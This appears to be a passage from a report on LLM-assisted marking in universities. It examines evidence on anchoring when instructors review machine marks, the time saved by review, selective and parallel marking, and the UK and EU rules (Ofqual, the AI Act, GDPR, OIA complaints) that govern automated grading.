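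These objections are stronger for feedback than for marks. A tutor who has watched a student struggle with statistics all term can write a comment that a marker who sees only the essay could not. But where a university marks anonymously, the human marker doesn't know the student either, and a marker who rewards effort or improvement is departing from the rubric. Some students may want that, but classmates who did better work with less visible effort would have grounds to object.

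Another objection is that marking is part of what students expect from a university in return for their work. A Manchester Metropolitan student asked who was learning if both students and teachers were using AI. Many OpRaise participants accepted that human markers differ, and some valued those differences, but they were less tolerant of differences between a human and a machine. This apparent double standard is easier to defend if students see a human mark as one reader's considered opinion and a machine's mark as a measurement, since people expect measurements to agree.

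Better technology would address only some of these concerns. Greater accuracy would help the North Carolina team whose features ChatGPT missed, and clearer explanations would help students who found the comments vague. Neither would satisfy a student who wants a lecturer to read the essay. Putting a person's name on the machine's feedback wouldn't either, unless that person had read the work.

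## What happens when instructors check the machine's marks?

Most researchers who test machine grading end by recommending that a person review the marks. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) is typical. The model proposes scores and feedback, the system flags doubtful cases, and the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. The recommendation assumes that instructors will notice the machine's errors and that reviewing will take them less time than marking. Few studies have tested either assumption. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who worked on one of these studies complains that people tend to assume human oversight works.

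### How a mark on the page affects the reviewer

Seeing another mark first pulls a reviewer's own mark towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose an instructor would give an essay 72 without seeing another mark. After seeing the machine's 62, the instructor may look for reasons to justify it and settle on 66. The essay then drops from a First to a 2:1 even though the instructor raised the machine's mark. If this happens often, full review removes only part of the machine's mark compression.

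Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, warns that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it themselves, especially when most of it is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking. An instructor who has approved thirty sound marks in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

The best evidence on whether reviewers correct a wrong mark comes from schools. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos recruited 1,339 teachers from regular day schools across Greece, who had taught for about 20 years on average. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10.

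Each teacher saw a proposed mark of 5 for work that either had four right answers and deserved 8, or had one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, then asked what mark the work deserved. The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the correct one, on average.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Correct mark | Distance when a "colleague" gave the 5 | Distance when an "AI" gave the 5 |
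|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Accepting the 5 would have left teachers 3 points off, and following the list would have corrected the error completely. Yet on average, each of the four groups corrected about half of it or less.

That looks like strong anchoring, but no group marked the work without a proposed mark. Some of the gap may come from teachers' own views, such as a reluctance to give any pupil 2 out of 10. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment with school teachers, includes a group with no AI mark, so it can measure how much the mark itself influences teachers.

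The Greek experiment is better suited to comparing the two labels. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the correct mark than teachers given the other label. The difference was 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations, which is the widely quoted 22% increase. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The AI label could have brought teachers 0.6 points closer to the correct mark or taken them 0.4 points further away.

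Dickinson concludes in Wonkhe that this deference hurts students. The extra deference to AI does, which matters for universities because models tend to mark excellent work too low. But whatever the label, teachers corrected less of the error when the mark was too generous. The effect of the label was also small compared with the 1.4 to 1.9 points that teachers left uncorrected in every group. On these figures, hiding the mark from a reviewer could help much more than hiding its source.

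The reason for the extra deference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took a harsh mark as a sign of a competent grader. But they asked teachers for their opinions of the grader only after the teachers had given their own marks, and their paper is inconsistent about whether teachers rated the AI's ability above or below a colleague's when the mark was harsh.

Deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Most lecturers belong to at least one of these groups, but the differences between groups were uncertain. Real marking also has no list of right and wrong answers, so reviewers might rely more on the machine's mark or might read the work more closely.

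### Time saved in two mathematics courses

The best university evidence on grading time comes from Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*. They ran six ten-minute tests, each with two handwritten exercises, in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Together, the tests could add at most one point to a final exam grade out of 20, so a marking error could have little effect on a student's grade.

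GPT-5.1 marked each answer five times from an image with no identifying details. A grader then saw the answer, the five marks, the model's reasoning and a provisional mark, which the grader had to accept or overrule. The provisional mark was the highest of the five, because the team considered accidental undermarking worse than overmarking.

Six experienced graders took part in the timing, two for each of six questions. Each marked sets of 30 answers both ways, one starting by hand and the other with the model's marks. Checking the model's marks took 23% less time on average than marking by hand (95% confidence interval 1% to 41%). Individual comparisons ranged from 42% less time to 32% more. In the two cases where graders were slower with the model, they had used it before marking by hand.

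The comparison leaves out preparation. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had to revise their marking instructions repeatedly. One early version gave 4 points out of 10 for factorising, and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that did not help solve the problem. A large course that reuses its questions can spread this work over many tests, but a lecturer who writes new questions for a class of fifty may never save enough time to make up for it. However, the graders who marked by hand worked from scanned tests on a screen and did not have to look up student numbers, so the team considers its estimate conservative compared with marking on paper.

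Williamson lists "no efficiency gain" among the drawbacks of having a person review every machine mark. The Brussels result suggests that a modest gain is possible, at least in mathematics. Graders may have saved time because the model's reasoning helped them find the line where a solution went wrong, which would not lower the quality of grading. Or they may have read the answers less carefully because a plausible mark was already there.

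The team found signs of anchoring. When graders could see the model's marks, the typical distance between their marks and the model's shrank, but the average distance stayed about the same because of a few large disagreements. In about 3% of the comparisons between a grader and the model, the gap was bigger than any between two people. The graders overruled the model by a wide margin in those cases, so the review caught some serious errors. The study doesn't show how many errors they accepted.

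Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see the anchor as partly useful because it steadies the marking, and graders reported feeling more consistent. But graders who start from the same mark will tend to agree whether or not that mark is right. A university that uses agreement between reviewers to check its marking should measure it on work the reviewers marked without seeing the machine's marks.

Staff can also find a tool efficient before they trust its marks. *CoGrader* (2025) describes a trial in which 12 lecturers and teaching assistants used a model to draft scores for project reports from a data visualisation course. On average, they rated its efficiency at 5.92 and the reliability of its first scores at 4.91. The reliability rating rose to 6.08 for the scores it produced after re-marking reports against benchmarks. These are opinions from a trial session, and all the participants came from one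 institution.

Marks are easier to check quickly in mathematics with a step-by-step key, because a reviewer can compare each awarded point with a line of working. To check a mark for a 1,500-word essay properly, the instructor has to read the essay, which is most of the work of marking it. Machine-drafted comments did not save TAs time in the two American university trials either, because the TAs wrote more feedback instead.

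### Reviewing only the uncertain marks

Saving more time requires leaving some marks unchecked. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called SURE, in which a person marks only the answers the model seems uncertain about. The study used the work of 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, with 130 coding exercises and open questions across five assignments.

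Three models each marked every answer 20 times, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A model's mark is the most common of its 20 marks, and its certainty is the share of runs that gave that mark. If 13 runs give an answer 0.75, five give 0.5 and two give 1, the model's mark is 0.75 and its certainty is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so a person would mark the answer.

The team set the threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. It looked for the threshold with the highest F1 score:

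**F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + wasted + missed)**

Here "caught" is the number of wrong marks sent to a person, "wasted" the number of correct marks sent to a person, and "missed" the number of wrong marks nobody checks. The formula treats a wasted check and a missed error as equally bad. A university that cares more about wrong marks than staff time would choose a higher threshold and save less of it.

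Selective review reduced manual grading time by 40% to 90% and made the marks more accurate than those of the unchecked models. When Korthals and colleagues combined the three models, 70% to 90% of students' assignment grades fell within the range of the human graders' grades. They repeated the test with GPT-5 and two other models and got similar results. GPT-5 did well enough on its own that they think such models might not need human checks.

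These savings come from a simulation. Four of the researchers had already marked some or all of the assignments, and the team replaced each flagged machine mark with one of theirs, chosen at random. They calculated the time saved from how long the original marking had taken. None of the graders saw a machine mark first, so the simulation does not include anchoring. An instructor who wants the same result should mark the flagged answers without seeing the model's marks.

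The method also can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If all 20 runs give 0.5 to an answer that deserves 1, the model's certainty is 1 and nobody checks the mark. A badly worded rubric can cause such errors. In earlier work on the same course, GPT-4o used a rubric that deducted the whole mark if a student did not "explicitly" mention division by zero. Students who wrote that "you cannot divide by 0" frequently lost the mark, and 45% of the marks on that question were wrong. Running the same prompt again would probably repeat most of these errors. Revising the rubric cut the share of wrong marks to 14%.

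On essays, mark compression is an error of this kind. If a model gave a First-class essay 62 on every run, that mark would appear certain. Adding a second model to the vote helps only if it doesn't share the error, and the models in the British psychology study mostly shared it.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tried a similar check with five runs per answer. They found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors, so they made human checking compulsory. Five runs measure certainty much less precisely than 20, and a mark out of 10 leaves more room for harmless variation than the five possible marks in Amsterdam. A lecturer can't assume that a threshold from one course will work in another.

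### Other ways of choosing what to check

Instructors can also divide the work by criterion. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* suggests letting a model check whether a student's software diagram includes the required classes, a task it almost always got right. These checks make up about 40% of the rubric, and people would still grade the multiplicities and the more complex relationships. This would probably save less than 40% of the grading time, because the class checks are also the quickest for a person to mark.

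Another option is to re-mark work near a grade boundary, since AlGhamdi points out that disagreement between the instructor and the machine affects those students most. But machine errors are typically large enough that much of the class would count as near a boundary. On AlGhamdi's 20-mark exam, Claude's total would usually be between just under one mark below the instructor's and about two marks above it. With grade boundaries at 10, 14 and 17, a rule that allowed for errors of that size would require re-marking nearly every paper with a total between 9 and 19.

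The rule would work no better for British degree marks. Every mark between 40 and 70 is within five points of a band boundary, and the models' average errors on the psychology assignments were five points or more, so instructors would have to check almost every essay.

Checking a random sample of marks takes less time than checking them all, but misses more errors. If a model gets 10 marks badly wrong in a class of 200 and an instructor re-marks 20 essays chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the 10 is about one in three. Williamson asks whether, if the instructor finds an error, someone must re-mark every piece of work, since the cause may be unknown.

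Selective review may also be unfair, because some students get a human mark and others a machine's. Williamson argues that, except on questions with a single correct answer, the two groups are in effect assessed by slightly different criteria. A university would need to check whether its review rule sends some groups of students to a person more often than others, which could happen if the model were less certain about unusual or non-native phrasing.

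### Marking in parallel

In parallel marking, the model serves as an independent check on a human marker. Williamson notes that this avoids anchoring and also lets the institution monitor its human markers. It is one of the uses of AI in marking that Ofqual most encourages.

Parallel marking saves work mainly in departments where two people now mark each assignment and the model could replace one of them. Elsewhere, a person still marks everything, and staff must also resolve disagreements with the model. In the British psychology study, the models and the human markers disagreed on the degree band for up to two-thirds of assignments, and re-marking all of those would mean a great deal of second marking.

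Seeing both marks can also anchor the person who resolves a disagreement. Given the Greek results, it would be safer for that person to read the work before seeing either.

### Ofqual, the EU AI Act and data protection

Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker of the qualifications it regulates, which include GCSEs, A levels, and vocational and technical qualifications in England. It doesn't regulate degrees, so neither this rule nor the working paper binds universities. But Williamson's discussion of what counts as human involvement applies to them too. Citing legal research, she notes that if a person accepts an AI's decision without challenging it, the AI is still the decision-maker.

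The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk at every level of education, including universities. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for education as 2 December 2027.

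From then on, a university that uses a high-risk grading system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the system, and tell students that the system helps to decide their marks. Public universities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The supplier must design the system so that overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. A university that builds its own grader takes on the supplier's heavier duties, and one that adapts a general chatbot for grading may do so too.

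The Act exempts some systems that only check a person's finished marking for anomalies, provided they don't replace or influence that person's assessment without proper human review. This exemption could cover some forms of parallel marking, but almost certainly not a model that proposes the first mark.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A mark that determines a degree class probably has such an effect. A university that lets a model set such marks by itself needs a specific legal ground, such as the student's explicit consent, and must normally let the student request human intervention and contest the result.

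Having a lecturer sign off on a machine's mark may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a machine's mark could itself count as an automated decision if reviewers nearly always accept it.

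The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the rule. It allows most solely automated decisions, as long as people are told about them and can make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a British university also has to show that its reviewers do more than approve marks.

### Academic judgement and complaints

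Students in England and Wales can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider the parts of a complaint that concern academic judgement, which the OIA defines as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student can't argue there that an essay marked 58 deserved 65, but the OIA can examine whether the university followed a fair process and what the facts were.

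Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that universities could lose this protection if they use machine marking, because it depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, so the OIA could investigate it. The law doesn't forbid a university to use a model, but to rely on the protection it would need to show that a qualified person made the judgement.

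In a case the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable for the university to give more weight to the marker's account of the marking than to an AI-detection tool's result. Such an account might also count as evidence in a department that formally uses a model, but it would have to explain what the marker did after the model produced its mark. The OIA did not have to decide whether a reviewed machine mark is academic judgement, so Dickinson's argument remains untested.

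Parallel marking would leave the clearest record, because instructors would record their own marks and reasons before seeing the machine's. Under full review, a log might show only that the instructor opened an essay and approved the machine's mark 40 seconds later, which would be poor evidence that anyone had judged the essay.

Appeals can't make up for weak checking. A student whose first-class work was given a 62 may have no way of knowing that the mark is wrong. If the student does suspect a mistake, the academic judgement rule may block the complaint unless the student can show that something went wrong in the process. To show that, the student would first have to know that a machine had proposed the mark.
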